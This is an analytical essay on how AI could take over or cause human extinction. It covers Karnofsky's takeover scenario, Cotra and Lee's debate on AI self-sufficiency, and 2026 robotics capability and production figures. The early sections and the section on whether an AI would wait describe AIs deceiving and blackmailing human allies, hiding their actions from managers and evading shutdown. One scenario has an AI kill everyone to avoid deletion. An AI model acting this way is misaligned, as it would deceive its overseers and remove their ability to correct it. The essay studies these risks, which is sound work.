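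He estimates those numbers using figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training a human-level system might take 10³⁰ calculations, while running one copy might take 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time for one copy. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

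The number of copies depends heavily on how much more computation it takes to train a system than to run it. If training took a hundredth as much computation and the computation needed to run each copy stayed the same, there would be about three million copies, which is still a large number of hackers. Karnofsky also treats the initial number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

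Karnofsky acknowledges that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off their servers, but he thinks the AIs would prepare by acquiring a base that people could not easily shut down. They might make money from financial trading or new inventions and use it to recruit human allies. Some allies might be deceived or blackmailed, while others might accept a genuine promise of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would buy property and rent servers in their own names, so the base would look like an ordinary business. Alternatively, the AIs might take over a company's servers and send its managers convincing evidence that everything was going well.

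Karnofsky expects the AIs to wait, as people do before a revolution, and to act together when they see a real chance rather than mount isolated attacks that are sure to fail. He expects some warning signs but doubts that governments would respond in time.

Karnofsky thinks limiting the number of AIs to prevent this might create a different danger. If human-level AI used only a tiny share of the world's computers, a single escaped system would face little competition for the rest. It could break into some servers, copy itself, find a few human allies and expand from there.

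Much of this assumes that the AIs cooperate. Karnofsky is right that having many companies and governments with their own AI would not protect people if those systems sided with one another. But systems with different goals might have good reasons to betray a plot, and a few informers among 300 million copies would be enough to expose it. The AIs would also have to hide their purpose from most of the people working for them, because people who will rent a server for money are much easier to find than people who will help to kill everyone they know.

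Most of the skills involved need no body. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), doomsday would become possible only if AI got much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The article also reports recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Better chatbots and coding agents could therefore make Karnofsky's story more plausible even if robots did not improve.

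His conclusion only partly conflicts with RAND's. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and two of those three outcomes leave people alive. His AIs also build factories, robots and military equipment once they have a safe base. In RAND's terms, they use persuasion and concealment to gain control of physical systems, then build the machines that would let them do without people. Cold Takes makes a good case that a takeover could begin without robots, but offers much less evidence that one could end in extinction without them.

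Karnofsky also considers mass unemployment a real concern. But if it were the biggest concern AI raised, he would probably still be working on poverty in low-income countries, because civilisation has survived world wars and enormous social change without seeming close to collapse.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of these risks, criticised RAND for asking how AI could kill everyone directly. It argued that people who seize power usually show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and seldom kill all their new subjects. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which led the Netherlands to surrender after killing about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of nine million. An AI system that had taken control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and over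 any length of time.

The Dutch example is weaker than it looks. At the same ratio of deaths to population, about a million deaths would make the whole world surrender, yet the Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the same war and kept fighting. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI without robots would need to replace those soldiers, presumably with people it had paid, threatened or persuaded. The Dutch also got their country back five years later because other countries had not surrendered.

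The argument about time is better. RAND's attacker has to hide its work, act before people can stop it and hunt down isolated survivors while civilisation collapses. An AI system in secure control would not have to hurry. It would already control the key physical systems and have much less need to deceive anyone. It would still need the aim of extinction and the ability to keep operating without human support, but over a century it could order people to build whatever robots it lacked.

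The Observatory mostly changes the question from whether AI could kill everyone to whether it could take over. RAND deliberately asked the narrower question about extinction, and its answer isn't wrong even if takeover is easier. But that answer covers only part of existential risk, since it leaves out permanent disempowerment.

The Observatory also complained that RAND considered only three methods, when a system much cleverer than RAND's researchers might invent a fourth. This is a fair criticism, since RAND's hypothesis covers every possible scenario, but it is hard to act on because it applies to any defence against a sufficiently clever opponent. Critics can at least check RAND's estimates.

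An AI system that had taken control might be less likely to cause human extinction deliberately. If its reason for killing people was that they could switch it off, that reason would no longer apply once they couldn't. It might then leave them alone, but it would not necessarily have a reason to keep them fed.

### Extinction as a side effect

People have driven many species to extinction without wanting them dead, usually by turning their habitats into farms and towns. AI industry could do something similar to people. Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise that AI can have catastrophic effects without hostility towards humans, so an AI system could cause human extinction without pursuing it as a goal or as a step towards another goal.

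*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies ways everyone might die, includes a scenario of this kind. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the same fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short, and some regions fill with pollution that poisons people but doesn't affect machines. People protest, but they have no money or political power left, and robots greatly outnumber them. Within a few years after farming is abandoned worldwide, most of the remaining humans have died, mainly from hunger. Machines kill some violent protesters, but nobody sets out to eliminate humanity.

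Energy use could also cause trouble by warming the planet. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) points out that if this heat became large enough compared with what the Earth normally radiates, the planet would warm until it radiated the extra heat as well. Humanity currently uses about 20 terawatts, only about a six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

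The danger would come from many years of fast growth in energy use. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) suggests that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year. If all energy use grew at 15% a year, it would double about every five years and increase a thousandfold in about 49 years. At 3%, that would take 234 years.

After a thousandfold increase, the extra heat would equal about a sixth of the sunlight absorbed. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth would have to become hotter by a factor of

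(1 + 1/6)^(1/4) ≈ 1.04.

That is a warming of roughly 10°C, before counting any effects of the warming itself, such as melting ice. It would be disastrous for farming and for people in hot countries, though it would not clearly kill everyone.

Half a century of 15% growth is a very large assumption. Solar panels on the ground would also add much less heat, because most of that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they would take up land that people might need for food. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* suggests that data centres could instead move into space and release their heat there. Whether AI industry did this would depend on its cost and on whether anyone could still insist on it.

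One sceptic in *Why They Disagree* argues that the Earth doesn't have enough energy and materials for runaway AI, and that a system that destroys its surroundings destroys itself. The first claim is a good reason to doubt unlimited growth. The second assumes that machines and people need the same surroundings. A data centre needs power, cooling and spare parts, but not wheat or clean air, so an industry could ruin the conditions for human life long before it ruined the conditions it needs to keep running.

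Vermeer's statement that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident therefore doesn't apply to a machine economy that crowds people out, which the team did not study. It studied nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating. Of the four capabilities, this case by definition doesn't require the aim of extinction. Persuasion and concealment may matter very little, since the whole process could happen openly and even legally, with companies buying one farm after another. It would require that people had become unable to stop it.

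AI would still need the other two capabilities, and in a stronger form. It would have to control land, energy and factories on an enormous scale, and keep its industry running while the people around it died. AIs confined to data centres could not do that. As long as the machines needed human electricians, miners and lorry drivers, whoever or whatever ran the industry would have a reason to keep some farms running to feed those workers.

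## What would AI need to keep running without people?

People build every machine that AI runs on and keep those machines supplied with electricity and spare parts. Ajeya Cotra, the AI researcher whose figures Karnofsky used to count copies, addressed this dependence in *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), published in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and the chips, factories, power supply and robots that sustain them, which together could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

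Cotra wanted a clearer target than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. By then people were arguing about whether AGI already existed, which was hard to settle because the term is so vague. Self-sufficiency is easier to judge. Today's AI isn't self-sufficient, because if everyone died tomorrow, the power would eventually fail and the AI would stop.

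Cotra's definition depends on how much work people have handed over to AI, as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might be able to run a power station through robots. But if people still ran the power stations and suddenly died, the system would have to try to build robots before the electricity ran out. Cotra is happy with this because she expects companies to hand over the work almost as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

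To survive, the AIs would have to repair and replace their equipment constantly. To multiply, they could start by making smaller versions of themselves, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually they would need more chips. In the long run they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the Sun and can knock out power grids.

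### From a quartz mine to a data centre

Following a single chip gives some idea of how much human work all this involves.

1. The mine. Miners dig out quartz, the mineral that supplies the silicon. Mechanics keep the diggers and crushers working, and lorry drivers take the rock away.
2. The silicon works. Furnaces turn the quartz into silicon. Other equipment purifies it, grows it into large crystals and slices them into thin discs called wafers. Operators tend the equipment and throw out flawed wafers.
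3. The chip plant, or "fab". Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on the wafers, and other machines etch them. Engineers adjust the settings of each machine, and technicians work night shifts to fix the ones that break.
4. Assembly and transport. Workers mount the chips in servers. Packers, dock workers and pilots move the parts between countries.
5. The data centre. Builders put up the hall, electricians wire it and technicians replace parts that fail. Outside, crews climb poles and wriggle through crawl spaces to mend the fibre-optic cables.
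6. The power supply. More crews build and maintain power stations and transmission lines, and more miners and drillers supply the fuel.

Even this list leaves out most of the work, because every machine on it has its own supply chain. The lithography machine needs lenses or mirrors, motors and very pure chemicals, and the digger needs tyres. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guessed that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to keep it running, and Lee agreed. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain and count how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

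### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Tens of millions of people would become unnecessary gradually. Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (April 2026) describes three thresholds that a sector of the economy might cross along the way.

- Adequacy: machines can produce something with no humans at all, however little.
- Parity: removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans would.
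- Supremacy: output rises when the humans leave.

A sector reaches adequacy if it would lose less than 100% of its output without humans, parity if it would lose less without humans than without AI, and supremacy if its output would rise without humans. The losses without humans and without AI need not add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra thinks farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery. They would fall by 100% without people, since combine harvesters need farmers to operate them. Farming therefore hasn't reached even adequacy, and according to Cotra no other major sector had either.

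People would still have plenty to do at parity. If *a* were 90% and *h* were 60%, the sector would have passed parity, yet it would lose more than half its output if the humans left. Supremacy would be much worse for workers. Cotra's example is chess, where a human who overrules a strong computer's moves makes its game worse. In a sector like that, hiring a person would not be worthwhile even if they worked for free.

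Cotra applies the thresholds to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI research designs better systems, and AI production includes everything needed to make and run them, such as chips, fabs, the companies that equip the fabs, and power plants. In April 2026 she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. If teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers, she expected them to get hopelessly stuck within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code for years might eventually make a little progress. No company would replace all its researchers with agents that could only just manage, so AI research could reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

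| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, so by about 2028 | Before parity, so by mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of parity, so about early 2031 | After parity |

The parity dates are Cotra's medians, so she thinks each is as likely to be too early as too late. The other entries follow from the order and spacing she describes in Planned Obsolescence.

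*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports those medians and gives its own slightly later ones of early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for production parity. Its production milestone is harder because it also includes winning wars. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, the research organisation where Cotra now works, uses a different threshold but also puts the automation of AI research in the early 2030s.

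Cotra's two parity dates are about two and a half years apart, but she may expect the step from one to the other to take less time than that. Each stage has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, pushing the later median further back. In one of Redwood's pairs of forecasts, the medians are around 3.5 years apart, while the typical gap between the two events is about 1.75 years.

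Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency, although the AI population might have to shrink first. For example, if the world's fabs make ten million AI chips a year and each chip lasts five years, they can keep fifty million in service. If output fell permanently by 99% when humans died, it would still support half a million. Cotra's April dates therefore imply that bare self-sufficiency is more likely than not by mid-2032. In January she said it might come within five years and would more likely than not come within ten.

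In her account, the route from research to production is short. At research parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of today's thousands. Progress would speed up, and the resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, such as mining, electrical engineering and controlling a robot. After that, she writes, reaching the production milestones would mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate. By the time AI reached production supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

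To keep running without people, AI would need machines to do a great deal of physical work. A better research system can design a better robot, but a person or another machine still has to build that robot, ship it to a mine and repair it when grit gets into its joints.

### Ten years or fifty?

Lee has spent years writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots, and he doubts this work will go quickly. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives.

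Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the company will need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot that can do everything a person can, Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

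Lee also points to the know-how in chip plants that nobody has written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan, Lee says, each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. So if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. An AI that had read every textbook would face the same problem.

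Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this know-how long before any such disappearance, because automating those jobs is profitable. She adds that a generally intelligent system could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable it would be to replace a fab's staff, since doing so would save their salaries but might not make the fab run much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects from AI companies. Lee accepted that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspected that the unwritten expertise was what made them hard to build elsewhere.

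Cotra's first reply is better because the experts in Lee's thought experiment disappear without warning, whereas real companies could spend years beforehand recording and copying what their experts do. Trial and error would be slower, because a wafer can spend months in a fab and a mistake may not show up until the end.

Lee also objects that AI would still need people for small jobs scattered across the world. If a factory needs copper from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Loggers, cable crews and maintenance workers are similarly spread out. A robot might do 99% of a job, but it often makes more sense to pay a person for the last 1% than to build a machine for it. Many factories already pair a cheap robot, bolted to the floor, with a worker who brings it boxes of parts. Lee therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for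 a long time.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these odd jobs. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern as mental work. Programmers first automated mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess one at a time, with special methods. Then AI companies trained systems on a very broad range of material, and the systems learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves out the source of the training material. The internet already held an enormous amount of writing, whereas nobody has a comparable record of how it feels to free a jammed valve by hand.

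Economic incentives support Lee's view on this point. A company that automates 99% of its work and then grows a hundredfold employs as many people as it did before, and its managers may be content with that. For AI to keep running without people, someone would also have to automate the last 1% in every industry it depends on, including some where there is little money in doing so.

AI companies may try to automate more than other companies do. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman planned to focus OpenAI's robotics programme on data centres and thought that self-replicating data centres were "within grasp". This supports Cotra's view that companies will want to automate the whole chain, but it is weak evidence that they can.

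Repair is probably Lee's most serious objection. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee accepts that manufacturers can predict how costs will fall as production grows, but cheap production doesn't help much if a robot's elbow motor wears out every week. He also suggests that machines may never copy some features of the body without completely different technology, just as engineers can build an airliner but nothing like a real bird.

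How much robot breakdowns matter depends on how long repairs take. If a robot works for seven days between breakdowns and another robot needs one day to fix it, the fleet spends a seventh of its working time on repairs, which is manageable. If each repair takes seven days, repairs take up all of the fleet's working time and leave none for other work, such as mining.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by the AI that controls them than by their bodies. Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that most of them can't do much useful work. Better AI might make the same hardware more useful. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots altogether. Highly intelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this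 out but thinks it could take decades. If it happened sooner, his doubts about motors and batteries would no longer matter, but nobody has much basis for predicting when it will happen.

Both forecasters are generalising from the field they know best. About a month after Cotra published her January 2026 predictions for software engineering, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that they already felt much too conservative. Lee has watched working robots spread more slowly than he expected. His objections make ten years look too soon, because self-sufficiency needs every link in the chain to work. But his own figure of under 10% in twenty years looks too confident, because human engineers developed the delivery robots and driverless taxis he cites, and AI may do much of the engineering for later machines.

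Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what would change their minds. Cotra would push her date back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years. Lee would move his date earlier if humanoid robots became cheap, easy to repair and numerous, even if their hands were poor, since people could fit machines with bigger knobs. They differ about specialised robots. Cotra would count any machine that takes over part of the chain as progress, while Lee thinks a boom in specialised robots with few humanoids would be a sign that people were still essential.

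### When people supply the hands

AI could run an economy long before it could do without human physical labor. Cotra describes people with cameras on their heads and earpieces in their ears, doing unskilled physical work while an AI tells them what to do. They wouldn't need to know how a chip factory works, because the AI would supply that expertise. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would accept it.

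Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people AI would need. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of humans to help with awkward tasks. Lee first said tens of millions. When Cotra pressed him, he said he wasn't sure whether it was millions or hundreds of millions, but that it was certainly more than thousands. He again cited geography, since a helper in Taiwan can't help at a mine in Chile. He also pointed out that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use bad robots and constantly repair or replace them.

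The number of workers an AI needs affects how easily people could refuse to help it. An AI that depended on ten million workers would also depend on the farms, hospitals and schools that support them and their families. It would struggle to hide what it was doing from all of them, and a strike could stop it. A thousand workers could live on one guarded site, and Cotra notes that at this scale a few willing or coerced helpers become a serious concern.

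Workers' leverage over AI also depends on how hard they are to replace. A chip factory would struggle if a few hundred lithography engineers walked out, but an AI that already had their knowledge could replace striking manual laborers with anyone physically able to do the work. Automating expert jobs would therefore weaken people's leverage over AI even if the total number of jobs stayed the same.

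### Would an AI wait until it could manage alone?

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues, much as Vermeer's team did, that AIs would destroy themselves if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient. If this is right, Lee's forecast puts human extinction by AI decades away, regardless of how chatbots develop.

An AI that plans well and needs to keep running to achieve its goals would have good reason to keep people alive until it could replace them. It might trick or threaten some of them into building the replacements. Cotra thinks it could take over the world and stay in control while still depending on human workers. She says nobody should put off safety measures until AI is obviously self-sufficient.

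Some systems might have no reason to keep running indefinitely, because staying in operation is useful to an AI only while its goal requires it. A system with the goal of winning a particular war would not need electricity after winning, and might accept a plan that destroyed both sides and itself. To cause extinction, though, it would need a method that kept working after it had stopped, such as the deliberate heating of the planet that RAND studied.

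An AI might also wrongly judge that it was ready to run without people. It could test its robots in one factory or mine, but it couldn't fully test a world without people while people were still there. Unwritten know-how makes this mistake more likely, because a system may not detect what it hasn't learned. In early 2026, Redwood Research found that AI agents could do months of useful software work when they could easily check the results. They had much poorer judgement on tasks that were harder to check, and they tended to decide too early that they had finished. Better systems should make fewer such errors, but it would be extremely hard to check whether an entire economy can run without people.

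An AI might even kill everyone knowing that it probably wouldn't survive without them. Suppose it expects people to delete it, and estimates its chance of survival at 5% if it does nothing and 10% if it kills everyone and relies on half-ready robots. If it cares only about surviving, it will choose the second of these two options. Taking control of people and keeping them at work would usually be a far better option, so this gamble makes sense only for an AI that can kill everyone but can't control them. That combination is odd but possible, because releasing a disease takes less organisation than governing a planet.

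An AI also wouldn't need to be fully self-sufficient when it acted. It could run on existing chips, solar panels and spare parts while it worked out how to supply itself. But that equipment would wear out. If restarting the fabs takes decades, as Lee says it could, and the chips last only ten years, the machines would stop before the fabs restarted.

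## What can robots do now, and how many are being built?

The best robots of 2026 can fold towels, sort car parts and make espresso, usually after training on that particular job. They fail often enough that a person has to stay nearby, and they could not run a chip factory or a copper mine. But their software improved a lot during the year, and companies are building them quickly.

### How a general-purpose robot works

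A traditional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. A general-purpose robot runs a *vision-language-action model*, an AI model that turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" into movement. Perlo and colleagues explain that these models generate movement by prediction. They repeatedly predict the next small motion, much as a chatbot predicts the next fragment of text.

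The Californian company Figure builds humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human shape. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that combines images from cameras in the robot's head and palms with readings from sensors that register touch in its fingertips and measure the position of its joints. The model sends commands to the legs, torso, arms and individual fingers, and updates them as the robot moves and the readings change. Another part of the system keeps the robot balanced. Figure trained that part entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 virtual environments at once.

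Other companies start from an existing language model. The American start-up Physical Intelligence took a Google model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and added a part with 860 million that produces the robot's motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The language model already contains a lot of general knowledge, such as what a coffee machine is for, so the robot doesn't have to learn this from scratch.

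Recorded movement is much scarcer than text, and companies have begun to collect it on a large scale. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movements. Figure also trains on first-person video of people. *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to help build the collection. By September 2026 this collection, called Index, was growing by about 35 minutes of recording every second, equivalent to 2,100 people filming without a break, according to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

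### Beds, brackets and T-shirts

That same month, Figure published what is probably the most informative robot test of the year. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy the living room, make the bed and fold towels. According to 腾讯科技, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

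The robots passed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure also tested a model with the same robot body and the same recordings of the three chores but no training on Index, and it passed 9%. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) judged that even the better result left a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable housework. The homes, toys and bedding were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained the model on all three chores elsewhere. The test is therefore good evidence that robots can use a learned skill in a new place, but almost no evidence that they can learn a new skill there.

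Google DeepMind released a new model on 10 November and tested it on more than 200 tasks. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rates rose from an earlier model's 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

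The company also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line ran. If 96% is the success rate for each bracket, a set of ten would be entirely right only about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), and somebody would have to find and fix the errors in the other sets.

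Physical Intelligence has gone furthest in testing robots on tasks they were not trained to do. Its *π0.7* (2026) reports "first signs" that a single model can recombine skills from different tasks, for example to use an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. The company also had the model fold laundry on a robot for which it had no folding data. Tokenfeed puts the success rate at 80% for T-shirts, about the same as for people operating that robot for the first time.

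Customers still have to adapt these models. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence concedes that "deploying robots is challenging" and offers developers a service for training its models on their own data. In an account the company published in February, one customer praised the robots' progress at packing orders but mentioned that a remote team intervened when necessary. In March, Physical Intelligence presented a memory system that lets robots do tasks longer than ten minutes. This is impressive progress, but a shift at a power station lasts hours. Investors still seem willing to fund the company. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, described its latest fundraising in October.

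### Do robots need better hands or better software?

Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their software, whereas Lee has serious doubts about their bodies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has a more specific objection about hands. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate between Cotra and Lee, Brooks argues that human touch is so complicated that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record the signals people use to guide their fingers. Without such recordings, a model has no data for learning this part of the skill.

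If Brooks is right, collecting more video will not be enough. A video of someone tightening a bolt shows where the hand goes, but not how hard it presses or the slight give a mechanic uses to judge when to stop. Lee similarly argued in the debate that dancing looks difficult but is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, whereas picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

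Collier also described a common reply, that a robot hand might manage without a human sense of touch by combining pressure and infrared sensors. Engineers do something similar with cars, adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) because cameras can't do everything a human eye can.

Remotely operated machines offer a stronger reply, because if a person can do a job by watching through a robot's cameras and moving its grippers, then the robot's body is good enough for that job and what it lacks is control. Surgeons already operate with tiny remote-controlled pincers. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, says Physical Intelligence has done high-precision work with only simple grippers, which suggests that software can make up for crude hands.

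Figure's experiment supports the software side, at least for housework, because the success rate rose from 9% to 56% with no change to the hands. But Figure has also added fingertip sensors and palm cameras to its latest robot, which suggests that touch matters too. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that one model could now control an entire humanoid but that dexterity still lagged.

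On the T-shirt task, the model did as well as human operators controlling the same robot. Better software may therefore add little, and the next improvement might have to come from the robot's body. But the operators had never used that robot before, and people usually get better at handling a machine with practice, so the software may still have room to improve.

For now, software seems to be the main limit on jobs like folding towels and sorting brackets. Brooks's objection is probably stronger for work that people do largely by feel, such as reaching behind a panel to start a nut on its thread. Repair work involves a lot of this. A machine that can do a job under remote operation may still be unable to do it cheaply for years without breaking down, so Lee's worry about repairs remains.

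### How many robots are companies building?

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimates of robot production, in which Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière counted robots of five kinds and asked what would happen if recent growth continued.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time | World in 2031 if growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 75 million |
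| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 24 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | Not given |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years | 593 million |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years | 312 million |

The humanoid projection is startling, and it is easy to see where it comes from. Output that doubles every six months quadruples every year, so after six years it would reach

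16,000 × 4⁶ ≈ 65.5 million humanoids in 2031.

Adding up production from 2025 through 2031 gives about 87 million robots. Epoch's 75 million corresponds to slightly slower growth. Three-quarters of the 87 million would be built in 2031, so if output that year only matched 2030's, the total would be about 38 million. The projection also assumes twelve consecutive doublings, after which annual humanoid production would roughly equal the world's annual production of passenger cars.

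Epoch distrusts this trend for two reasons. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million. And most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, a market that can't absorb tens of millions of them. Epoch considers the trend for quadrupeds more reliable because customers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers have also brought quadruped prices more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

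Newer figures show that the humanoid trend has held so far. If it continued through 2026, companies would build about 64,000 humanoids that year, about 21,000 of them in the first half. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two counts of worldwide shipments for those six months, 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 from the market researcher IDC, up 432% on the year before, a rate that doubles shipments every five months.

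Chinese industry bodies give higher figures. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that one alliance counted more than 30,000 shipments from Chinese companies alone, and that another report claimed more than 40,000. Nobody seems to know the true number to within a factor of two. The lower three figures are probably a better guide, because they agree fairly well with one another and bodies that promote an industry have a reason to count generously.

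The bank Morgan Stanley has also raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 humanoids to 50,000, as Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) describes growing use in industry, which may weaken Epoch's doubt about who is buying the robots. But none of these counts measures how much work the robots do once they reach a factory.

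About 97% of humanoid robots come from China, according to *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026), which attributes this share to cheap hardware, a deep supply chain and heavy state support. Two companies, Agibot and Unitree, control about three-quarters of the market. This concentration makes it somewhat easier to imagine the scenario Vermeer and colleagues described, in which an attacker takes over huge numbers of robots through one software update.

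### Gearboxes and factories

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A gearbox at each joint trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. These gearboxes have to be very precise, and Epoch AI found that they limit humanoid production more than any other part. The basic humanoid in its study needs six gearboxes of a type called planetary and four of a type called cycloidal. The world makes about three million planetary gearboxes and two million cycloidal ones a year, so

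3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 and 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000.

The supply of either type of gearbox therefore limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers get every gearbox. At the current rate of growth, production would reach this limit in about 2028. Cameras, batteries and wiring are nowhere near running out.

The ceiling will rise, because gearboxes are much easier to make than computer chips and don't need clean rooms. Epoch expects gearbox output to grow at least fourfold by 2030, and thinks 10 to 30 times is plausible if demand surged. But better hands would use up some of the gain. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators (the devices that move its joints) in each hand, and Epoch thinks that if other companies copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many gearboxes. That would cut today's ceiling to below 170,000. So if Brooks is right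 about hands, useful humanoids will also be harder to mass-produce.

Factories take time to build as well. A company with plenty of money could build one in China in six to nine months, but it would take two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant started trial production eight months after construction began. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. To build ten million humanoids a year, the world would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's enormous plant in Texas. These would take only around 40,000 people to construct and 40,000 to 120,000 to run.

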